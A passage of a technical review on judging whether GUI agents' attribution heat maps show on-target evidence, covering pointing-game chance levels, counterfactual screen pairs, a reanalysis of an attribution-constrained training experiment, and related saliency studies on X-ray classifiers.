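### What a random point would score

Scrollable regions would also be a very easy standard to meet. *Chart the Invisible* counts a region as full-screen if it covers more than 75% of the screen, so a random point would land in such a region more than 75% of the time.

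The larger the target, the easier it is to pass any pointing game by chance. The Follow button on the invented profile page fills 16,000 of 2,000,000 pixels, so a random point passes 0.8% of the time. If the target is a banner filling 30% of the screen, a random point passes 30% of the time. On a test set of half such buttons and half such banners, an attribution method that picked points at random would score 15.4% on average.

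A simple correction compares the pass rate with this chance level:

corrected score = (pass rate − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance lowers a 60% pass rate to 59.7% for the button and to 42.9% for the banner. The browser icon in Chen, Sun and colleagues' example fills about 0.6% to 0.7% of its screen, so chance could explain very little of an 81.5% pass rate on targets of that size.

The rule for passing also changes the chance level. If an evaluator divides the profile page into 50 squares, the Follow button touches two of them. If any overlap counts as a pass, a random square would pass 4% of the time, five times the rate for a random point.

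Random points are also too weak a baseline when targets tend to be in the same place. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that pointing to the centre of a photograph already does well in the pointing game. For profile pages, pointing to the upper right might do as well. An evaluator can measure this effect by scoring the heat map from one page against the target box from another. Only the part of the original score above that baseline suggests that the map follows the target itself.

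### Evidence on a rival element

An attribution that misses the target may highlight empty background or another element that the agent might have clicked. A background highlight is hard to interpret because it could come from a region that is too large, from the effects of masking, or from an agent that uses the page layout.

A highlight on a rival is better evidence of confusion than a highlight on the background, partly because rivals are small. Suppose that when an agent confuses Like with Follow, the map's strongest point falls on the Like button on 40% of screens. A random point would fall there 0.8% of the time, so this result is 50 times as likely with a confused agent as with a meaningless map. Now suppose the background covers 70% of the page, and a confused agent's strongest point falls there on 30% of screens. A highlight on the background is then more likely with a meaningless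 map than with a confused agent.

Highlighting on a competing element also suggests a specific error to test for. If the agent confuses the Like and Follow buttons, changing the Like icon should affect how often it clicks Follow. Zhang and colleagues found that most wrong clicks land on another element.

An agent can still have a legitimate reason to use a rival element. If it is told to click "the second Delete button", for example, it has to notice the first. The test for confusion described earlier can also detect this use. If hiding the rival makes the correct click less probable, the agent was using the rival to find the target, perhaps as a landmark.

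### Other standards

One alternative is to annotate every region that an agent may need. Arras and colleagues did this for computer-drawn scenes with three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. Their dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve several. The program that represents a question also identifies the relevant objects, so nobody has to mark them by hand.

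Two proposed measures don't require a heat map to fill an object's whole outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls on the relevant objects. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that fall on those objects, where K is the number of pixels the objects contain. These measures would help with buttons, since an agent may need only the word "Follow" to identify the right one. If the word took up 3,000 of the button's 16,000 pixels, a map that highlighted it exactly would have an overlap of only 0.19 with the target box.

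A program that writes relational instructions for GUI agents already has the location of the landmark in each instruction, so it could record that location as an extra region of evidence. On pages without such instructions, the extra regions could come from the links between controls and label text that browsers use to name the controls. These links exist only where developers have added them, and W3C notes that even text hidden off-screen can name a visible control, in which case the screenshot doesn't contain the evidence.

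A second alternative is to list forbidden cues, such as advertisements and rival buttons, and accept everything else. Ross and colleagues did this by marking the pixels that a classifier should ignore. Annotators then don't have to foresee every useful piece of context, but the test misses bad cues that they didn't think of or that can't be marked on the screen, such as position memory. Most random maps would also pass, since forbidden cues usually cover little of the screen.

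A third option is to compare two versions of a screen that differ in one relevant respect, called a counterfactual pair. This requires the correct action for each version but no box around the evidence. The table applies all these standards to the file list.

| Standard | Row-reading agent | Button-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| The top region is the target button | Fails | Passes |
| The top region is in the target's row | Passes | Passes |
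| The top region is not in the other row | Passes | Passes |
| Hiding the file name makes the click less likely | Passes | Fails |
| The click follows the file when the names swap | Passes | Fails |

If more regions are allowed, the row-reading agent passes, but the button-only agent still does too. Annotators would have to mark which of the allowed regions an agent must use. In this example it must use the file name, and hiding the name leaves the button-only agent's click at 0.90.

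An evaluator can judge both agents correctly from the counterfactual pair, without a heat map. An agent that picks a button at random gets both versions right 25% of the time, so an evaluator needs several pairs. Five correct pairs in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand attempts.

Pairs could also test the decision to scroll. The evaluator would show the same list once with the target in view and once after scrolling past it. *Chart the Invisible* used separate click and swipe cases, so other differences between the screens may have contributed to the gap in success rates.

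### The case for keeping the box

Defenders of the box can reply that most of these examples are exceptions. When an instruction names one visible element, the text that identifies the element is normally inside it. If an agent told to click "Follow" relies mainly on something else, suspicion is reasonable. The boxes are also already available, while every alternative needs extra annotation or altered screens.

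The Gitea data in *Right Click, Wrong Box* partly supports this reply. Of 3,586 instructions, 86% matched the text of exactly one element on the page, and only 8% matched several elements that did different things. An agent could therefore have identified the large majority of targets from their own text.

The 86% figure is probably higher than ordinary use would produce. The researchers left out 443 elements with no visible text, and the instructions quoted the text of the remaining elements. With the rewritten instructions described earlier, the success rate under the box rule fell by 10 to 16 percentage points. Unusable rewrites explain part of the drop, but ordinary requests probably also require more than matching a label.

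The box is therefore a fair first approximation for direct instructions, if someone examines the failures. Chen, Sun and colleagues' ordinary agent failed the pointing game on 18.5% of items. Sorting those failures into rivals, useful context and background would show how many involved an off-target cue. Without that step, comparing two agents by pass rate could favour the wrong one, because the heat map of an agent that reads more of the screen has more chances to peak outside the box.

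## Whether on-target evidence goes with task success

An agent that draws its evidence from the right element should also click that element more often. Without this link, developers who care about results have little reason to check region-attribution heat maps. The most direct evidence on this link comes from the GUI experiment in *Where Not to Learn*, which Chen and colleagues released in February 2026 and have since revised.

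### Four ways to train one agent

The experiment uses the agent AgentCPM-GUI and the 936 single-step Android tasks in Chinese described earlier. According to *AgentCPM-GUI* (2025), the agent's developers had already trained it with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning (GRPO), so the starting model had already learned from rewards.

Chen and colleagues trained this model further in four ways, with one training run each. The simplest was ordinary fine-tuning on the recorded thoughts and clicks. The second added their attribution constraint, and the revised paper includes two more as controls. They judged all four by click success and by the pointing game, using EAGLE to explain the thought and the click together.

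The constraint acts at every fifth training step. EAGLE finds up to two top regions out of 50, and the program measures how far each one overlaps the target box. Write φ(v, H) for the overlap between region v and box H, and τ for the lowest acceptable overlap. The first penalty, the deviation loss, is:

deviation = Σ F(v1) × [φ(v1, H) < τ]

The sum runs over the training examples in a batch. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so an off-target top region costs its full EAGLE score F and an on-target one costs nothing. The redundancy loss covers the regions ranked after the first:

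redundancy = Σ max(0, Δr − γ) × [φ(vr, H) < τ]

This sum also runs over the ranks r from 2 upwards. Δr is how much the region at rank r raises the score, and γ is a small gain that the method allows. The total loss is the ordinary training loss plus half of each penalty.

On the invented profile page with four regions, the position-memory agent's top region was the rest of the layout, with a score of 1.30. If its second region were also off-target and added 0.20, and γ were 0.05, the penalty would be 0.5 × 1.30 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.725. The label-reading agent has no deviation loss because its top region is the Follow button. Its second region, the layout, added 0.30, so with the same γ its penalty is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Training therefore penalizes the first agent much more, but it also penalizes the second for using the layout.

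The February version is inconsistent about whether that second penalty should exist. In its introduction, other regions can contribute freely once the top region is on target, but the redundancy formula has no such exception. A separate listing for the GUI agent stops checking once a region covers 75% of the target, and it penalises any top region that isn't wholly inside the box. That rule would penalise the agent even for a region that contained the whole Follow button, if the region also included some background. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between these rules.

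### The two controls

The attribution constraint uses target boxes during training, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only the recorded answers. An improvement could therefore come entirely from the extra annotation rather than from EAGLE. The first control, the box-guided augmentation described earlier, uses the same boxes to blur or blank out the target's surroundings. The screenshot's size and the click's coordinates don't change. At test time, the agent receives the whole screen without a box.

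The second control rewards clicks. It starts from the fine-tuned agent and continues with GRPO, using four sampled answers per prompt and no attribution scores. Each answer earns a reward R:

- R = −1 if the answer has an invalid format or an empty thought.
- R = −0.5 if the format is valid but the type of action is wrong.
- R = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6g if both are right.

For a click inside the target box, g is 1 and the total reward is 1. For a click outside it, g depends on the distance d from the box, measured in thousandths of the screen's width and height:

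g = −min(d / (1000√2) / 0.25, 1)

On the profile page, a click on the middle of the Like button is 140 units from the Follow button, which gives g = −0.40 and a reward of 0.16. A click just outside the Follow button gets a reward of almost 0.4, and a click more than about 354 units away gets −0.2. Because both axes run from 0 to 1,000 whatever the screen's shape, missing by 100 pixels upwards on this page lowers the reward half as much as missing by 100 pixels sideways.

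GRPO then divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average by the group's spread. If three of the four clicks land in the box and one misses, the size of the miss cancels out, so a click 5 units away gets the same penalty as one 300 units away. The distance term matters only when at least two answers in the group miss by different amounts.

Like other click rewards, this one doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, and any thought will do as long as it isn't empty.

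### What the four agents scored

| Training | Click success (%) | Pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.61 | 81.53 |
| Box-guided augmentation | 86.15 | 84.62 |
| Click reward | 87.69 | 76.92 |
| Attribution constraint | 89.23 | 86.15 |

Among three of the four agents, better evidence goes with better clicks. The exception is the agent trained on the click reward, which has the second-best success rate but the worst result in the pointing game. Its clicks were better than with ordinary fine-tuning, but its evidence was on target less often.

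An advocate of attribution can take this as a warning about rewards based on results. Such a reward reinforces any cue that leads to the right place, so it strengthens habits that work on the training screens along with real reading. Some results on stated reasoning are consistent with this concern. Hu and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for matching the reference action could still plan to stop and then click. In the PACT experiments, correcting wrong actions without checking the plan raised click accuracy but lowered the agreement between plan and action.

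However, Cheng and colleagues found that agents trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning relied somewhat less on remembered positions than other agents did. Rewarding agents for results evidently doesn't always make their reasons worse.

The low pointing score could also come from a change in how the agent words its thoughts, which reinforcement learning can cause. EAGLE scored the thought along with the click, so a reworded thought could change which region ranked highest even if the click depended on the same pixels as before.

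### The counts behind the percentages

Chen and colleagues don't give the number of test screens, but it was probably 65, because all their percentages fit a set of that size. For example, 55 of 65 is 84.615%, and 53 of 65 is 81.538%. For sets smaller than about 740 screens, the click success rates are possible only if the size is a multiple of 65. A set of 130 would also fit, but only if all eight counts behind the table were even, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times.

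Among the screens that pass the pointing game, the paper also reports click success of 96.22% (51 of 53) for ordinary fine-tuning and 100% for the attribution constraint. The counts below use these rates to fill in the four cases from the start of the discussion, in which a click is right or wrong and its evidence is on or off the target. They are reconstructed from the published percentages and don't appear in the paper.

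| Training | Right click, on target | Right click, off target | Wrong click, on target | Wrong click, off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Box-guided augmentation | 53 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Click reward | 49 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Attribution constraint | 56 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Each agent succeeded clearly more often when its evidence was on-target. After ordinary fine-tuning, 51 of the 53 cases with on-target evidence succeeded, compared with 4 of the 12 with off-target evidence. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even on 65 screens. The link is weakest for the agent trained on the click reward, which succeeded in 8 of its 15 off-target cases.

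A click with on-target evidence is more likely to be right, but there is almost no such link between agents. The correlation between agents' click success rates and pointing scores is about 0.2, and with only four agents, even a much higher correlation would be little evidence that agents with better pointing scores click better.

With ordinary fine-tuning, misses appear to have been farther from the box when the evidence was off-target. The mean distance error was 94.71 over all screens and 7.11 over those that passed the pointing game. The reconstructed counts imply that the two misses with on-target evidence were about 188 units from the box on average, and the eight with off-target evidence about 722. The agent with the attribution constraint had an overall error of 78.64, and its seven remaining misses averaged about 730. The constraint seems to have removed a few misses without bringing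 the rest any closer. These averages are rough because some failures contain no click, a case the paper's definition of distance error doesn't cover.

### How much of the link is built in

When an agent chooses the wrong button, its evidence should come from that button. EAGLE explains the click the agent made, so if an agent mistakes Like for Follow and clicks Like, a faithful map will highlight Like. This single mistake counts as both a wrong click and off-target evidence. The large distances in the off-target misses suggest that many of them happened this way, with the agent choosing an element in another part of the screen.

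Such cases account for most of the contrast. Of the ten failures after ordinary fine-tuning, eight had off-target evidence. If the agent picked the wrong element in all eight, the heat map adds no information beyond the click itself. Further analysis could check whether the evidence lies on the element the agent clicked. If it does, the wrong click is an ordinary confusion. If it lies somewhere else, that suggests a habit or a problem with the map.

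Target size could also produce some of the link. A large button is easier to click, and a heat map's peak is more likely to fall on it. Suppose half of the screens have large buttons, on which the agent always clicks correctly and always passes the pointing game. On the other half, it clicks correctly 70% of the time and passes 63% of the time, with no connection between the two. The averages would be close to those of the fine-tuned agent. Success would be 88% with on-target evidence and 70% with off-target evidence, even though the evidence made no difference on any screen. This 18-point gap is much smaller than the observed 63 points, so size alone is an unlikely explanation, but a fair analysis would still compare targets of similar size.

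If a person had reviewed every off-target case from the fine-tuned agent, they would have checked 12 of the 65 screens and caught 8 of the 10 failures. But the map can't be used as an alarm in practice, because the pointing game needs the target box, and a system that already knew the right button would not need to inspect the evidence.

Correct clicks with off-target evidence bear on the agent's reasons because nothing in the result suggests a problem. There are 4, 3, 8 and 2 of them. Some may come from habits like position memory, and others from legitimate use of a label or neighbouring element that falls outside the box and is wrongly counted as off-target. Changing each of these screens and running the agent again would distinguish the two, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

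### Whether the four agents really differ

The best and worst click success rates are 58 and 55 of 65 screens. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z ≈ 0.8. For the pointing game, the best and worst results are 56 and 50, which gives z ≈ 1.4. Values below about 2 are usually treated as compatible with chance.

These calculations treat the screens as separate samples for each agent. If all four agents answered the same 65 screens, a paired test could be more sensitive, because it counts only the screens on which two agents differ. The difference in clicks still wouldn't be significant. Even if the constrained agent won three screens and lost none, the p-value would be 0.25. In the pointing game, six wins and no losses would give p = 0.03, but seven wins and one loss would give p = 0.07. Telling which of these occurred would require each agent's result on each screen.

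The most striking difference is in how many correct clicks had off-target evidence, with 8 of 57 for the click-reward agent and 2 of 58 for the attribution-constraint agent. An exact test gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.09, depending on how it counts extreme results in the opposite direction. This is suggestive, but the comparison was chosen after the results were known, as the pair that differed most among the six possible pairs of the four agents.

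A larger test would help. An evaluator would need about 270 screens per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one between the best and worst pointing scores. For a difference as large as the one in click success, they would need about 830 screens per method, nearly the size of the whole dataset.

More screens wouldn't remove the uncertainty from training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each GUI agent only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. *Right Click, Wrong Box* reports that changing the random seed alone could move a score on ScreenSpot-v2 by 2.6 points, and click success here spans only 4.6 points. The agent trained on the click reward had already been fine-tuned, so part of its gain could come from the additional training steps.

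Box-guided augmentation is the fairest comparison for the attribution constraint because both use the same boxes, as Chen and colleagues also say. The constraint gets two more clicks right and passes the pointing game one more time, but it needs up to 99 EAGLE evaluations for each example it checks, while augmentation only edits some of the training images. The experiment doesn't show that attribution adds anything to what the boxes already provide.

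### Evidence from X-ray classifiers

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the same link on a larger scale, using medical images and ten training runs per method. They initially assumed that a classifier with well-placed evidence would generalise better, but ended up doubting it.

They built two datasets, each with a misleading clue. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the clue was which X-ray collection an image came from. In the training images, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, but in the test images 90% came from another, so a classifier that had learned to recognise the collection would fail. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the clue was the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

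The researchers then tried several ways of training the classifier to rely on marked regions. "Masked" training shuffles the pixels outside the region, much as box-guided augmentation blurs the area around a button. ActDiff penalises differences between the model's internal features for the masked and the full image, and GradMask penalises sensitivity to pixels outside the region. The last row of the table is for the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

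The table gives the AUC on the test images, followed by the overlap between the heat map and the marked region. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing yields 0.5.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC / overlap | Pneumonia: AUC / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
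| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.05 |

Several methods improved the classifier's performance on the changed images, but the best classifier never had the best-placed evidence. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap fell to the lowest in the table. For enlarged hearts, masked training gave the highest average AUC, but its overlap was well below that of ActDiff or GradMask.

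The link did hold on a set of simple artificial images where the misleading clue was a small box in a bottom corner. On these images, the classifiers with more evidence on the marked shapes also did better on the test. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image, as the box does. A difference between two X-ray collections, for example, may affect every pixel slightly.

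GUI agents can have both kinds of problem. A distracting Like button resembles the small box, so shifting the agent's evidence away from the button could well improve clicks on new screens. Position memory is more like the X-ray collection, because it isn't tied to a screen region that a heat map could mark or a penalty could suppress.

The X-ray results don't apply directly to GUI agents because the classifiers were small, the heat maps mostly came from gradients, and the marked region for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small datasets with large shifts. Still, their experiment is the better test of whether on-target evidence predicts success under new conditions because, unlike the GUI experiment, it changed the test images in a known way.

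### Whole tasks and changed interfaces

A small gain in accuracy per click, if real, could greatly improve task success, because users' tasks rarely take a single click. If a task needs ten correct clicks and errors are independent, the fine-tuned agent, with a success rate of 84.61% per click, would finish 19% of tasks. The constrained agent, at 89.23%, would finish 32%.

*MMBench-GUI* supports part of this reasoning by connecting accurate clicks to finished tasks. With the same model planning the steps, a better model for locating elements multiplied task success by 2.8, a gain of 17.25 points, and success rose roughly in line with grounding accuracy. This result does not show what evidence the clicks were based on.

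*GUI-Libra* (2026) gives two reasons why scores on single recorded steps can fail to predict success on live tasks. Small mistakes change which screens the agent sees next, so it soon reaches screens that the recorded steps don't cover. Also, several actions may advance the task, but only the recorded one counts as correct. The first reason makes the evidence behind an agent's clicks more relevant, because an agent that clicks from habit does best on familiar screens, and one wrong click may take it to an unfamiliar one. The ten-click calculation would then overestimate the agent's success, because its errors would come in clusters.

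No published study appears to have tested whether region evidence predicts success over whole tasks or on changed interfaces. The closest studies each cover part of the question. Nam and colleagues compare whole-task success with the evidence that appeared on the agent's screens, but they don't examine which region led to a click. *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an attribution method to explain errors on ScreenSpot-Pro and traces them mainly to high image resolution and crowded, confusing interfaces, but ScreenSpot-Pro tests only single clicks on saved screenshots.

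*V2P* (2026) reports that penalising attention outside the target improves grounding. But models of this kind, like GUI-Actor, click the patch they attend to most, so moving attention onto the target also moves the click there. The improvement therefore doesn't show that better evidence leads to better clicks in an agent that writes coordinates.

In the February version, Chen and colleagues tested their method on altered inputs only by adding random noise to photographs for the image classifiers. With noise, the constrained CLIP classifier was still more accurate than the one given ordinary fine-tuning (61.57% compared with 59.95%), but its accuracy fell further (3.9 points compared with 0.8). For ResNet-101, the constrained version's accuracy fell less (10.2 points compared with 13.3). Because the two classifiers show opposite patterns, these results don't establish that the constraint makes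 a model more robust. Adding noise to photographs is also a poor test of how a model handles a button that has moved.

Interfaces that differ between users would be a more natural test. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), six mobile agents attempted the same tasks on phones personalised for different invented users. They finished 50.0% of tasks on average, and 40.7% when the instruction only implied what the user wanted. The same task could succeed for one user and fail for another, and failures were concentrated at steps that involved the user's own content. A remembered position is least likely to help on those screens. The results cover success and progress through each task, so we can't tell from them whether the agents that succeeded on a new user's screen were the ones that read it.
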